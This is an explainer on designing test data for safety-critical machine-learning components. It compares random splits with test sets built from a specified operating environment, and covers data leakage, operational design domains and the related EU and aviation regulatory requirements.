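# Designing test data from the operating environment for safety-critical machine learning

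## Why a random split of development data can mislead

A machine-learning component learns its behaviour from examples, whereas a conventional program follows rules that a programmer wrote. To build software that finds pedestrians in an automated car's camera images, for example, engineers collect many thousands of street images, people mark the pedestrians in them, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its output agrees with the marks. No line of the finished program states what a pedestrian looks like, so nobody can check the program by reading it. Engineers instead run it on further examples and count its mistakes. The choice of those examples matters a great deal in a safety-critical system, one whose failure can injure or kill people.

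Teams usually test a component on a random part of the data they collected to build it. This shows how the component performs on more data of the same kind, but the data it receives in use may be different. The alternative, which takes more work, is to first describe the conditions of use (times of day, weather, kinds of road) and then use that description to decide which test data to collect and how much of each kind.

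### Training, test and operational data

*Development data* are all the data a team gathers while it builds a system. The team trains the component on most of them, the *training data*, and keeps the rest as *test data*, on which it runs the finished component and counts failures. (Many teams also keep back some validation data for choosing between versions of the component, which are not considered here.) *Operational data* are the inputs the system receives once it is in use, so nobody has them during development.

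A *random split* divides the development data by chance, often with 80% going to training and 20% to testing. The two parts then closely resemble each other. If 2% of all the images show rainy nights, about 2% of the test images will too. In *Open Problems in Engineering and Quality Assurance* (2018), Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, of the Japanese car-parts maker DENSO, observed that a random split makes training and test data alike but does not show how either relates to operational data. In *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019), they added that practitioners often tacitly assume all three are similar. They proposed specifying the distribution of the test data in advance.

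### The case for the random split

A random split needs only data that the team already has. Anyone with the same files and random seed can repeat it exactly, so research groups can compare their components on the same test items. It keeps developers from picking easy test items, deliberately or otherwise. It also addresses the problem that a network can memorise its training images, which makes its score on those images a poor guide to its score on others.

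A random split has a statistical justification when every item in the development data is drawn independently from the operating environment, with the same probabilities as in use. Photographs of every part on one production line, taken under fixed lamps, may come close to meeting this condition. When it holds, the test set is a random sample of operation that the component has not seen, and the share of failures in it is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate in use. A single test may overestimate or underestimate that rate by chance, but the error is not systematically in either direction, and it shrinks as the test set grows.

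Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at the supplier Bosch write in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2024) that even an approximately independent and identically distributed sample is very difficult to achieve in road traffic. The inputs have many dimensions, and rare events are together too probable to ignore. For practical reasons, test drivers also tend to set out from a few depots, and they probably do more of their driving in working hours and decent weather than customers will.

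### What happens when the proportions differ

The effect of wrong proportions is a matter of arithmetic. Divide operation into cells, each a combination of conditions such as rain at night. Write p for a cell's share of operation and f for the component's failure rate within it, that is, the share of inputs in that cell on which it gives an unacceptable output. The overall failure rate R is the sum, over all n cells, of share times failure rate:

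R = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + … + pₙfₙ

The table below uses the example of a pedestrian detector and four cells. The shares of operation come from Kuwajima and colleagues, who used them to illustrate their proposal. The failure rates and the shares of the development data are invented.

| Cell | Share of operation | Share of development data | Failure rate | Points added to the rate in use | Points added to the rate on a random split |
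|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine day | 40% | 80% | 2% | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Fine night | 30% | 10% | 4% | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Rainy day | 20% | 8% | 5% | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Rainy night | 10% | 2% | 15% | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| All | 100% | 100% | | 4.5% | 2.7% |

The random split gives a failure rate of 2.7%, but the rate in use is 4.5%, two-thirds higher. The detector and its failure rate in each cell are the same in both columns, so the difference comes entirely from the cell weights. Rainy nights produce a third of the failures in use but a ninth of those in the test, and they account for 1.2 of the 1.8 percentage points between the two rates.

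Wrong proportions can also make a component look worse than it is. If the team had collected equal amounts of data for all four cells, the same detector's measured failure rate would have been 6.5%, well above its rate in use. But there is reason to expect a random split to underestimate the failure rate. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that learning algorithms keep the average error low by trading performance on rare cases for better performance on common ones. The cells that are scarce in the development data therefore tend to have high failure rates, and a random split gives them little weight. Errors then rise when the rare cases become common. The report gives the example of a medical imaging system that is trained on patients of a university hospital and then used among military veterans or in a rural area.

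A larger test set does not correct this error, because a random split of any size has the same proportions as the development data. With 1,000 independent test images, the 95% confidence interval around 2.7% runs from about 1.7% to 3.7%. With 100,000, it runs from 2.6% to 2.8%. The true value of 4.5% lies outside both intervals, and the larger test only makes the wrong estimate look more reliable. Holding out half the data instead of a fifth does not help either, nor does averaging the results of repeated splits with new random seeds. Collecting more images on the same routes at the same hours may improve the detector, but it leaves the proportions unchanged.

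One thing in the example is too kind to the random split. It assumes that the detector fails on rainy nights equally often in the test and in use. In practice a cell such as "rainy night" contains many streets, cameras and styles of clothing, and the development data cover some of them. Let q be a cell's share of the development data and g its failure rate on the random split. The gap between the rate in use and the rate in the test then has two parts:

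R(in use) − R(test) = sum of (p − q)g + sum of p(f − g)

In the example, the first sum is 1.8 points and the second is zero. Real comparisons usually include both. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) separates them for a clinical prediction model by selecting the patients at each outside hospital who resemble those in the development data. Ordinary validation showed a gap between internal and external performance at four hospitals. With matched patients, the gap remained more pronounced at one of the four, where the model may be less reliable than internal testing suggested. At the other three, a different mix of patients is a more likely explanation.

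### Measured gaps between a random split and somewhere else

To measure the effect directly, Essus, Vatsavai and Rachunok (2026), in *Data Leakage Inflates Generalizability of Power Outage Prediction Models*, tested the same kind of model on both a random split and data from elsewhere. Their models use the weather to estimate how many customers in a county lose power on a given day. The data cover 28 dates with unusually widespread outages on the US East Coast between 2018 and 2023. The researchers trained a standard model, an ensemble of decision trees, under three designs. The first used a random 80–20 split, repeated 20 times. The second kept one of 13 states out of training and tested on it. The third did the same with one outage event at a time.

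| Test data | Mean error in customers | Mean error as a share of customers |
|---|---|---|
| Random 20% | 1,807 | 0.060 |
| A state absent from training | 2,186 | 0.061 |
| An event absent from training | 2,766 | 0.078 |

A utility would use such a model during the next storm, which cannot be in the training data. On storms absent from training, the error, measured in customers, is 53% higher than on the random split. The random split is easier because it puts some counties hit by a storm into training and their neighbours, on the same day, into the test.

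In the last column, where the model predicts the percentage of customers without power, it does almost as well on average in an unfamiliar state as in a familiar one. Essus and colleagues attribute the difference between the count and percentage results to population. A count of customers depends heavily on how many people live in a county, and a model that was not trained on a state has no past counts for it. The percentage results also vary a good deal between states. In Delaware and Massachusetts, the models did worse than a baseline that always predicts the mean of the test data. That baseline is demanding, since no forecaster knows the mean of a storm in advance, but a model meant to direct repair crews ought to beat it.

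Medical studies make the same kind of comparison, usually between an internal test set and patients at other hospitals. *Detection of basal cell carcinoma on whole-slide images from Mohs micrographic surgery* tests a model that looks for skin cancer on tissue slides. The model found 99.1% of the cancerous slides in an internal test set of 228 slides, but only 87.8% at Helsinki University Hospital and 80.7% at Radboud University Medical Center. False alarms also became rarer at Radboud, so part of the drop there came from a decision threshold that suited the new slides poorly. A hospital that used the model with its original threshold would still have missed those cancers.

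Such drops are common but not inevitable. In *Automated interpretation of cardiotocography using deep learning in a nationwide multicenter study*, a model that reads fetal heart traces reached an AUC of 0.880 internally and 0.862, 0.895 and 0.862 on three external sets. (The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random abnormal case above a random normal one.) A buyer could not have predicted from the two medical models' internal scores which one would perform about as well on external data.

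### Near-duplicates on both sides of the split

A random split often puts nearly identical items in the training and test sets. A car at 50 km/h moves less than half a metre between consecutive frames of ordinary video, and a pedestrian on the pavement hardly moves at all. If a team randomly assigns 80% of such frames to training and 20% to testing, each neighbour of a test frame has an 80% chance of being in the training set, and the chance that at least one of the two is there is 96%. Nearly every test image then closely resembles a training image that the network saw with the right answer, so the network can pass the test by remembering. Engineers call this *leakage*, meaning that information about the test items reaches the component during training.

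Leakage lowers g, the failure rate measured within a cell, which adds to the error from wrong proportions. Suppose twins in the training set halved every measured failure rate in the running example. The random split would then give 1.35% instead of 2.7%. Weighting the cells by their true shares of operation would raise the estimate to 2.25%, still half the real 4.5%.

Leakage is especially likely for rare conditions, because the few images of them may all come from one or two drives. *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026), based on interviews with automotive engineers, reports that one effect of leakage is high performance on scenarios with little data, where the team had expected poor results. One of the engineers interviewed had pooled the images from several vehicles and split them at random, 70% for training and 30% for validation. Leakage can also occur without video. Wildlife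 cameras fire in bursts and photograph the same background for months, so *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) rejects a random split of images as a safe default. In medicine, several scans of one patient can end up on both sides of the split.

Simple checks can find matching images in training and test sets. *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) compares every training image with every test image in a 70–30 split of the training images from KITTI, an older driving data set. The comparison used a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint of an image's coarse structure, and found 851 pairs with identical hashes. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, checked a repackaged release of mountain-search photographs and found that 66 of its 103 test images were byte-for-byte copies of training images.

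Venkat and Anjali also compared two ways of splitting a data set of thermal images of people filmed from drones, in which they identified 39 recording blocks. The published split has frames from all 39 blocks in both training and test data, and on it their detector found 32.7% of the people. When they kept whole blocks out of training, it found 12.3%. They call the comparison exploratory and not a clean measure of leakage, because they inferred the blocks from frame numbers and had chosen one detector setting using frames that later served as test data. The second flaw should, if anything, have raised the 12.3% figure.

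A study in automated driving used a more careful design. NAVSIMv1 is a standard benchmark for models that plan a car's path from its sensor data, with recordings from Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. Its score falls when a planned path leaves the road, comes close to other objects or makes little progress. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found that 89.6% of the benchmark's test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They made a new split with separate areas for training and testing, trained the same models on each split, and scored both versions on the same 7,941 scenes, which were in neither training set. However, the training data for the original split often included the same streets, recorded on other drives.

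| Model | Trained on the original split | Trained on separate areas | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 | 6.1 |
| LTF | 81.0 | 77.2 | 3.8 |
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 | 3.4 |
| Ego-MLP (no sensors) | 64.3 | 62.8 | 1.5 |

Ego-MLP receives only the car's own motion and cannot recognise a place, so its small loss indicates the effect of changing the training data alone. DiffusionDrive lost 6.9 points where a training drive of the original split had passed the spot and 0.7 points elsewhere, a pattern that is hard to explain except by memory of places. The usual practice of testing each version on its own split's test set would have hidden much of this effect. Tested that way, LTF lost only 0.3 points and Ego-MLP gained 2.3. Poh and colleagues trace these results to the different composition of the two splits, which masked a change in failure rates.

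This finding conflicts with a result from earlier in 2026. Löwens, Funke and Condurache left Pittsburgh out of DrivoR's training data and saw no drop on a related benchmark that partly uses computer-rendered scenes. They concluded that memory of places was an unlikely explanation for driving scores. Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment on recorded scenes with DiffusionDrive and LTF, and both models lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point in the other cities. The two experiments used different models as well as different scenes, so it remains unclear whether the effect also occurs with rendered scenes.

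Leakage does not always inflate test scores by much. For a model that detects new construction on satellite images, *Monitoring Unplanned Construction Using Satellite Change Detection* (2026) reports a mean AUC of 0.913 with random splits and 0.903 when all patches of one scene stay on the same side of the split. The random split gave the higher AUC in 20 of 30 repetitions.

The common remedy is to divide the data by group, so that all frames of a drive or all scans of a patient go to the same side, but a poorly chosen group can still mislead. Kang (2026), in *Forward-Facing Near-Infrared Adds Little to Colour for Farm-Machinery Traversability*, studied a set of tractor recordings already split by sequence. Different sequences revisited the same plots, so the same sites appeared on both sides. Under that split, a near-infrared camera seemed better than a colour camera at finding the edges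 of rice paddies. The advantage disappeared once Kang kept the sites apart, so a farm-machinery maker relying on the original split might have bought a second camera unnecessarily. Grouping also doesn't correct the proportions of the development data. The new driving split still draws its test scenes from the same four cities and recording campaign, and a group-wise split of the pedestrian images would still contain about 2% rainy nights.

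Strict separation of training and test data can also mislead. Kang cites an objection from map-making that a test using only unvisited places is far too pessimistic about accuracy within the region already sampled. If a shuttle bus will operate only on the route where the team recorded its data, it will pass the same buildings every day, and what it has learned about them is a legitimate part of its performance. A car sold across a continent will mostly drive on streets that were not in its data. Putting adjacent video frames on both sides of a split is an error in either case, because no vehicle encounters the same instant twice. Whether sharing a street is an error depends on where the system is supposed to work, which the development data do not show.

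## Specifying the operating environment before collecting test data

In most branches of engineering, engineers specify where a product must work before they build it. A pump manufacturer states the temperatures and pressures a pump must withstand, designs the pump for them, and then tests it under them. Kuwajima and colleagues (2019) argue that machine-learning components lack such a requirements specification. The test set is the only precise statement of what the component must handle, and a random split draws that set from whatever data the team happened to collect.

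Kuwajima and colleagues propose that the developer and the customer agree at the start of a project on the conditions that the test data must contain, the share of the data for each condition, and the performance the component must reach in each. The two parties derive this description from the intended use before anyone collects images to fit it. The training data correspond to a design specification in conventional engineering, since engineers can influence a network through the examples they choose.

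Under this scheme, training and test data can have different proportions of each situation. *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (Cappi, Chapdelaine and colleagues, 2020) is a set of recommendations from a French research institute and its partners in rail, aviation and car parts. It says a team may deliberately over-represent difficult or critical situations in training data, such as an aircraft's take-off and landing, but the proportions in data used to test performance in operation should match those in operation.

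Both DENSO papers present the idea as a proposal with made-up numbers, and neither tests it on a real component. They also note that even a well-specified test set does not show how a network reacts to tiny, deliberate changes in an image. To find that out, a team has to generate altered versions of the test images.

### The DENSO example

The environment part of the example is the table of shares from which the four cells of the previous section come:

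| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | 40% | 30% |
| Rain | 20% | 10% |

The performance part is a confusion matrix for each cell, a table that sets what was really in the image against what the component reported. In 2018, Kuwajima and colleagues gave matrices for fine days and rainy nights only. Their 2019 version has one for each of the four cells, but the weather makes no difference to the required values, so two matrices are enough to show them all:

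| Cells | What is there | Reported as pedestrian | Reported as vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine day, rainy day | Pedestrian | 90% | 10% |
| | Vehicle | 20% | 80% |
| Fine night, rainy night | Pedestrian | 85% | 15% |
| | Vehicle | 15% | 85% |

Each row adds up to 100%. By day, the component must recognise at least 90% of pedestrians and may mistake at most 10% of them for vehicles. It must recognise 80% of vehicles by day, and 85% of each at night. A component's *recall* for pedestrians is the percentage of real pedestrians that it recognises.

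The 2018 footnotes justify the numbers differently. They give priority to *precision* on pedestrians on fine days, because there are many pedestrians then, and to precision on vehicles on rainy nights. Precision on pedestrians is the percentage of objects reported as pedestrians that really are pedestrians. It depends on the mix of objects in the test data as well as on the matrix. Suppose the daytime test images show 300 pedestrians and 100 vehicles. The component correctly reports 270 pedestrians and wrongly reports 20 vehicles as pedestrians, so its precision is 270 out of 290, or 93%. With 100 pedestrians and 300 vehicles, the same matrix gives 90 correct reports and 60 wrong ones, a precision of 60%. A precision requirement must therefore also specify how many objects of each kind the test data contain. The 2019 footnotes no longer mention precision and only give priority to pedestrians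 or vehicles.

The matrix in the example assumes that every object gets one of two labels, but a real detector can also miss a pedestrian or report one where the road is empty. Covering these cases requires an extra row and column for "nothing". The reason for the different values by day and night also needs scrutiny, because it rests on how common pedestrians and vehicles are in each cell and leads to a weaker requirement for pedestrians in the dark, where human drivers also have trouble seeing them. In the 2019 paper, Kuwajima and colleagues mention another possible reason, the seriousness of a mistake, which may be greater for pedestrians on a city street by day and for vehicles on a motorway at night.

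### Describing the environment on the road and in the air

The shares and matrices depend on first deciding where the system will operate. Carmakers call the result the operational design domain (ODD), which states the conditions under which a system is designed to work. They can write one using a taxonomy such as the international standard ISO 34503, which arranges the possible conditions in a tree. Its main branches are scenery (such as road types, junctions and tunnels), environmental conditions (such as weather and light) and dynamic elements (such as other traffic). For each branch, the carmaker states which values the automated driving system must handle.

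Testers of automated cars usually turn an ODD into scenarios, which are short sequences of events. Kuwajima and colleagues describe how PEGASUS, a German project of carmakers, suppliers and research institutes, does this. A *functional scenario* describes a situation in words, such as a pedestrian crossing in front of the car. A *logical scenario* adds parameters, such as the pedestrian's speed and distance, and gives their distributions. Testers then draw values from these distributions to get a *concrete scenario*, which they can run in a simulator or stage on a test track.

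Much of this is irrelevant to a component that processes single images, because a sequence of events affects it only through the images it receives. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) presents a different approach, developed in an aviation standards committee, that describes an ODD as a region in the space of the data. Engineers list the parameters, the permitted range of each and, where relevant, how often its values occur. Typical environmental parameters are temperature and wind and, for a camera, brightness, contrast and blur. Operational parameters include altitude and speed. A third group covers the health of the system, such as whether it must keep working with a failed sensor.

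Engineers can then sort any data point by its position relative to this region. Points in the interior are ordinary cases. An *edge case* has exactly one parameter at its permitted extreme, while a point at a corner of the region has several. The component must behave correctly in all of these cases that can occur in its intended use. Points outside the region are outliers, and the rest of the system has to keep them from reaching the component or at least recognise them.

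The scheme also exposes mistakes in the ODD itself. In an example from Kaakai and colleagues, engineers specify a component for take-off by altitude and speed alone, with speeds up to Mach 0.4, or 40% of the speed of sound. Heavy cargo aircraft can exceed that speed during take-off, so either the component is not meant for them or the engineers missed a requirement. A less obvious mistake is leaving out air temperature, which affects the Mach number. In unusually warm air, the component can receive a combination of speed and altitude that looks ordinary but requires a different response. In-flight monitoring may not catch this, because a monitor can only check the parameters someone thought to include.

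### The ODD of a component and the ODD of the whole system

The two industries apply the term ODD at different levels. A road ODD normally covers the complete automated driving system. In aviation, the conditions for the whole system form the *operational domain*, and engineers give each part its own ODD when they divide up the system's tasks. According to the *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), this extra step is needed because the description of the whole system is not detailed enough for choosing a model's data.

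A model's ODD can be smaller than that of the system it belongs to. In the take-off example, the machine-learning component must handle altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. Kaakai and colleagues restrict the model to sea level and above because there are too few data on take-offs below sea level to train it. The system can still operate below sea level, but another function must then take over from the model. A take-off exactly at sea level is therefore an edge case for the model but an ordinary case for the component that contains it.

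A component's operational design domain (ODD) can also be larger than the vehicle's, which gives a safety margin. Suppose a car may drive itself only in rain below a certain intensity. When the rain gets heavier, the car needs a few seconds to detect the change and then stop or hand over to the driver. The pedestrian detector still has to work during those seconds, so its ODD must include somewhat heavier rain than the car's. A test set that stopped at the car's limit would leave out the rain conditions in those seconds, when failing to detect a pedestrian could kill someone.

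Some parts of the car's ODD, such as the availability of mobile data, matter little for the same detector. Others have to be restated as properties of the image. The car's ODD may list a dirty windscreen as a maintenance issue, but for the detector it means a loss of contrast in part of the image. Similarly, the distance to a pedestrian becomes the pedestrian's height in pixels, which also depends on the lens.

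### From the ODD to a test set

The following procedure fills in the DENSO proposal for the pedestrian detector. The shares come from the example above, and the other values are invented.

The operational design domain (ODD) states that the detector works in a shuttle car on the streets of one named city, at up to 50 km/h, all year, by day and by night, but not in snow or fog. Images of snow therefore do not count towards accepting the detector. The car must still recognise snow and stay parked, which needs a separate test.

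*Choosing attributes and their values.* Useful attributes are likely to affect the images and can be determined for each image. The appendix of the document by Cappi and colleagues gives attributes and values for a camera that reads railway signals. The attributes include fog, rain, the position of the sun, graffiti on the signal, and things that might hide it, such as vegetation, birds and plastic bags. For many attributes, the appendix also gives a way to obtain the value. Weather records can supply the amount of fog, astronomical tables give the sun's elevation, and a map and the train's position show whether the train is in a station or a tunnel.

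The pedestrian example needs only time of day and weather, but "night" and "rain" still need definitions that two people would apply in the same way. Here, night begins when the sun is 6 degrees below the horizon, the end of civil twilight. A program can calculate this from the time and position stored with each image, so no annotator has to judge whether a picture looks dark. If the team used sunset instead, more than an hour of twilight a day in central Europe would count as night instead of day, and in winter part of that twilight falls in the rush hour.

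If a team defines rain as at least 0.5 millimetres per hour over ten minutes, according to weather radar, then lighter drizzle counts as fine weather, and so does a wet street after a shower. If the team expects reflections and spray to impair the detector, it should add the state of the road as a separate attribute. Similarly, the sun's elevation does not show how bright a street is under lamps or a thundercloud, so Cappi and colleagues list ambient light, measured with a light meter, alongside the sun's position.

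*Excluding impossible combinations.* All four cells of the example can occur, but with more attributes, many combinations are impossible. Suppose the attributes are light (day, twilight, night), rain (none, light, heavy), sun glare (present, absent) and road type (open road, tunnel), which give 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 combinations. The sun is below the horizon in twilight and at night, which rules out 12 combinations with glare. Rain does not fall inside a tunnel, which rules out another 8 and leaves 16.

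Glare in a tunnel should stay in the specification, because a low sun can shine straight into the camera as the car approaches the exit, where a pedestrian may be standing. Kaakai and colleagues give an example of a justified exclusion. An aircraft standing still at 15,000 feet is within the permitted ranges of speed and altitude, but it cannot be about to take off, because no airport has a runway that high. A team should exclude a combination only if it cannot occur, not because nobody has filmed it yet.

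Each cell needs its own share, because totals for single attributes do not determine the shares of their combinations. In the DENSO table, 30% of operation takes place in rain and 40% at night. These totals allow any share of rainy nights from 0% to 30%. The share in the table is 10%, but it would be 12% if rain and darkness were independent.

The team must also state what the percentages are shares of, which Kuwajima and colleagues leave open. If rainy nights make up 10% of driving time, but the shuttle meets a quarter as many pedestrians per hour then as in the other cells, rainy nights account for only 2.7% of the pedestrians it meets. Shares of pedestrians are the natural choice for measuring missed pedestrians, and shares of driving time for measuring false alarms, so a full specification needs both. The rest of this example uses shares of pedestrians.

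*Set the required performance for each cell, and the number of test items needed to check it.* On rainy nights, the detector may miss at most 15% of pedestrians. A small test could show a lower rate by luck. Cappi and colleagues recommend the following bound, where p is the true failure rate, p̂ the rate observed in the test, n the number of test items and δ the accepted risk that the bound is wrong:

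p ≤ p̂ + √(2p̂ · ln(1/δ) / n) + 2 · ln(1/δ) / n

Suppose the detector misses 12% of the pedestrians in the test, and the team accepts a 5% risk. With 300 pedestrians, the true rate could be as high as 18.9%, so the test does not show that the detector meets the requirement. With 1,200 pedestrians, the bound falls to 14.9%, just below the limit. The formula holds for a test set of any size, but a team can use it to calculate how many items it needs only after deciding how low the bound must be.

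If rainy nights are 10% of the set and must contain 1,200 pedestrians, the whole set must contain 12,000:

| Cell | Share | Pedestrians in the test set | Pedestrians the detector must find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine day | 40% | 4,800 | 90% |
| Fine night | 30% | 3,600 | 85% |
| Rainy day | 20% | 2,400 | 90% |
| Rainy night | 10% | 1,200 | 85% |

The rarest cell therefore determines the size of the whole collection. The formula also assumes that the test items are independent draws from the target distribution. A pedestrian who stays in view for ten seconds appears in hundreds of frames, but those frames should count as about one draw.

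*Collecting and labeling to the specification.* Cappi and colleagues recommend completing the specification before collection starts and checking the data against it afterwards. They give the example of a set of animal pictures in which every cat is indoors with a food bowl and every dog is outside in front of something green. A network could tell the two apart by the background. A specification that required both animals in both places would have prevented this, but only if somebody had thought to include place as an attribute.

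According to Cappi and colleagues, the images should also come from an *acquisition chain*, meaning the sensor and everything that processes its signal, as close as possible to the one in the product. To validate the complete system, they recommend data from the actual chain. A team that uses other equipment should identify the differences and estimate their effect. If old footage has a higher resolution than the shuttle's camera, the team can reduce it, but this doesn't help with footage whose resolution is too low, even if it shows the rainy nights that are missing.

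Besides keeping near-duplicates on one side of the split, Cappi and colleagues recommend keeping the test set secret until the team has fully validated the model. The people who train the detector can know the specification, since they have to design training data that meet it, but they should not see the test images.

If the testers report after every version that the detector fails on rainy nights near the station, the developers will fix that and ask for another test. After several rounds, they will have adapted the detector to test images that were supposed to be unseen. Cappi and colleagues therefore ask the test team to decide in advance how much it can tell the developers about the results. To find weak points during development, a team can use a separate validation set built to the same specification.

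*Each assumption needs a recorded source.* The 10% for rainy nights might rest on last year's trip records from a similar shuttle, combined with radar data, and on the assumption that the timetable stays the same. If the operator later adds late-evening trips, someone can find this entry and correct it. Cappi and colleagues ask for a similar link between data and requirements. A team must be able to trace each data set to the ODD, and to restore or regenerate any item it used for training or testing, including every change made to the item since it left the sensor. An auditor can then trace a disputed image back to the drive during which it was recorded, or start from a phrase in the ODD, such as "all year", and look for the winter images.

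### What laws, standards and regulators ask for

In the European Union, part of this procedure is becoming a legal duty for high-risk AI systems. Article 10 of the AI Act requires training, validation and test data that are relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete in view of the intended purpose. The data must take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system. Providers must also state their assumptions about what the data measure and represent, and identify gaps in the data. The article gives no numerical threshold or method for deciding when data are representative enough.

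These duties do not apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include safety components in the management of road traffic, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* gives these dates, which were then still a proposal. The amending law that contains them entered into force on 27 July 2026, as *The National Law Review* reported that month in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force".

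However, Article 10 will not apply directly to the shuttle's pedestrian detector. The Act leaves cars and aircraft to their own rules, and the EU is to carry over the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into those rules. Carmakers can meanwhile use ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI safety in road vehicles that ISO published in December 2024. Under this specification, the team must derive and check requirements for a data set, much as it would for a product part. The properties to consider include completeness and representativeness. The document is voluntary and ranks below a full ISO standard.

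Aviation has gone further. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that regulators could not simply keep the existing software standards because these assume that engineers develop a program from requirements, not from data. EASA's concept paper addresses this with numbered objectives, several of which match steps of the procedure above. Under DA-04, a company seeking approval must write requirements for its data, including completeness, representativeness and the independence of the training, validation and test sets. Under DA-07, the company validates these requirements, and EASA expects experts to review whether the ODD has the right parameters, ranges and dependencies between parameters. Under DM-01, the company collects data according to the ODD.

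Later objectives cover checking the result. For DM-07, the verification of the data, EASA describes ways of compliance that it expects to accept. DM-07-1 concerns completeness. A company can divide the range of each parameter into intervals, which splits the ODD into small boxes, and count the data points in each box. These boxes are the same as the cells in the pedestrian example. DM-07-2 concerns representativeness, which requires the company to know how often each condition occurs in operation as well as the counts. DM-08 and LM-16 extend the checks to the ODD itself and to the tests of the trained model, which must cover the whole ODD.

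None of this is binding yet. The objectives quoted here are from Issue 02 of the concept paper, which dates from March 2024 and offers guidance until formal rules exist. EASA (2026) has since published a proposed Issue 03, which covers more AI techniques and more highly automated systems, and took comments until 12 August 2026. For the formal rules, EASA has separately proposed detailed specifications, in notice NPA 2025-07, that respond to the part of the AI Act containing Article 10. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, EASA plans a second notice in 2026 that would add these specifications to the regulations for each branch of aviation.

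Companies will find it easier to write the requirements than to prove that their data meet them. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) describes a two-year research project for EASA that tested methods for assessing data completeness and representativeness on aviation tasks, such as finding aircraft damage in photographs. The consortium identified more than fifteen factors that influence these two properties, but none of the methods or tools it tested could isolate even some of them. Experts had to interpret all the results carefully. The consortium recommends starting from the ODD to decide which data to collect, as in the DENSO proposal, and then using the trained model's behaviour to find what the specification missed.

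## The view that test data should mirror the proportions of operation

Kuwajima and colleagues call for test data that matches the proportions of operation, but their example has only four cells. A train or a car meets far more combinations of conditions than anyone could list in a table. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) argues for mirroring operation and gives a method for doing so when there are very many cells. He works at the Berlin company ITPower Solutions, and his main example is a self-driving train.

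### What a promise of accuracy refers to

A supplier promises that a program can tell dogs from cats in photographs taken in Germany and will be right 90% of the time. In Wiesbrock's example, the customer asks two experienced testers to check this with 1,000 images each. The program recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, but the testers choose different mixtures:

| Test data | Dogs | Cats | Correct answers |
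|---|---|---|---|
| First tester | 100 | 900 | 94% |
| Second tester | 900 | 100 | 86% |
| German ratio of dogs to cats, about 3:4 | 429 | 571 | 90.7% |

The first tester would accept the program and the second would reject it, although both would find the same success rate for each animal. They disagree only about the mixture of animals, and the right mixture is Germany's because the promise specifies Germany. Wiesbrock applies this to safety claims. If a supplier states that a system detects people on the track with a sensitivity of 99.9999%, the claim means that the system misses at most one in a million of the people in its expected environment. The same system would have a different sensitivity with a different mixture of people, weather and track.

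The 3:4 ratio describes animals living in Germany, but the program receives photographs. If 80% of the photographs show dogs, the program is right only 87% of the time, which is less often than promised. As in the shuttle example, the specification must therefore state what each percentage is a share of.

Real systems show the same effect. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o, an older language model, scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. If 80% of a user's questions were like those in the first test and 20% were like those in the second, about 84% of the answers would be correct. With the proportions reversed, about 62% would be correct.

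Wiesbrock also argues that only the rate of wrong answers, not a single one, can be a reason to reject a neural network. A failed test of a conventional program usually leads to a faulty line of code that a programmer can correct, but a neural network has no such line, and some errors will always remain. Braband and Schäbe (2020), of the train maker Siemens Mobility and the inspection company TÜV Rheinland, likewise argue in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* that many machine-learning models are statistical models and that a safety assessment has to concentrate on the model. Wiesbrock somewhat understates what engineers can learn from a single failure, since they can retrain a network on images like the one it got wrong. But retraining changes the whole network, so they would need to measure the error rate again.

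*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) shows how such a rate enters a safety argument, using a component that may miss at most 0.2% of stop signs. The team tests it on 100,000 images of stop signs from public streets in Germany, and fewer than 149 misses support the claim with 99.99% confidence. A miss rate of exactly 0.2% would produce 200 misses on average, but the limit is lower to allow for chance. The calculation holds only if the images are a representative sample of those streets. If every image came from a summer drive, even zero misses would be no evidence that the component detects signs half covered by snow.

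### The same idea in conventional software testing

Software engineers were matching test data to expected use before they tested neural networks. They draw test cases from an *operational profile*, a target distribution over the demands that users will make on a program. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) calls this an established practice for conventional systems, supported by industry standards.

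Zhao explains the practice by separating two purposes of testing. In *debug testing*, engineers look for failures so that they can remove the causes, and they choose difficult or suspicious cases. In *acceptance testing*, they treat the system as if it were already in use and ask whether it fails rarely enough. A test set designed for debug testing does not show how often failures will occur in use.

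In Adams's study of nine large IBM software products, about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Zhao calculates that removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) make a similar point about neural networks in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*. Testers often search for slightly altered images that make a network fail. If they ignore the operational profile, they are likely to use their testing budget on images that are unrealistic or that the network will rarely receive.

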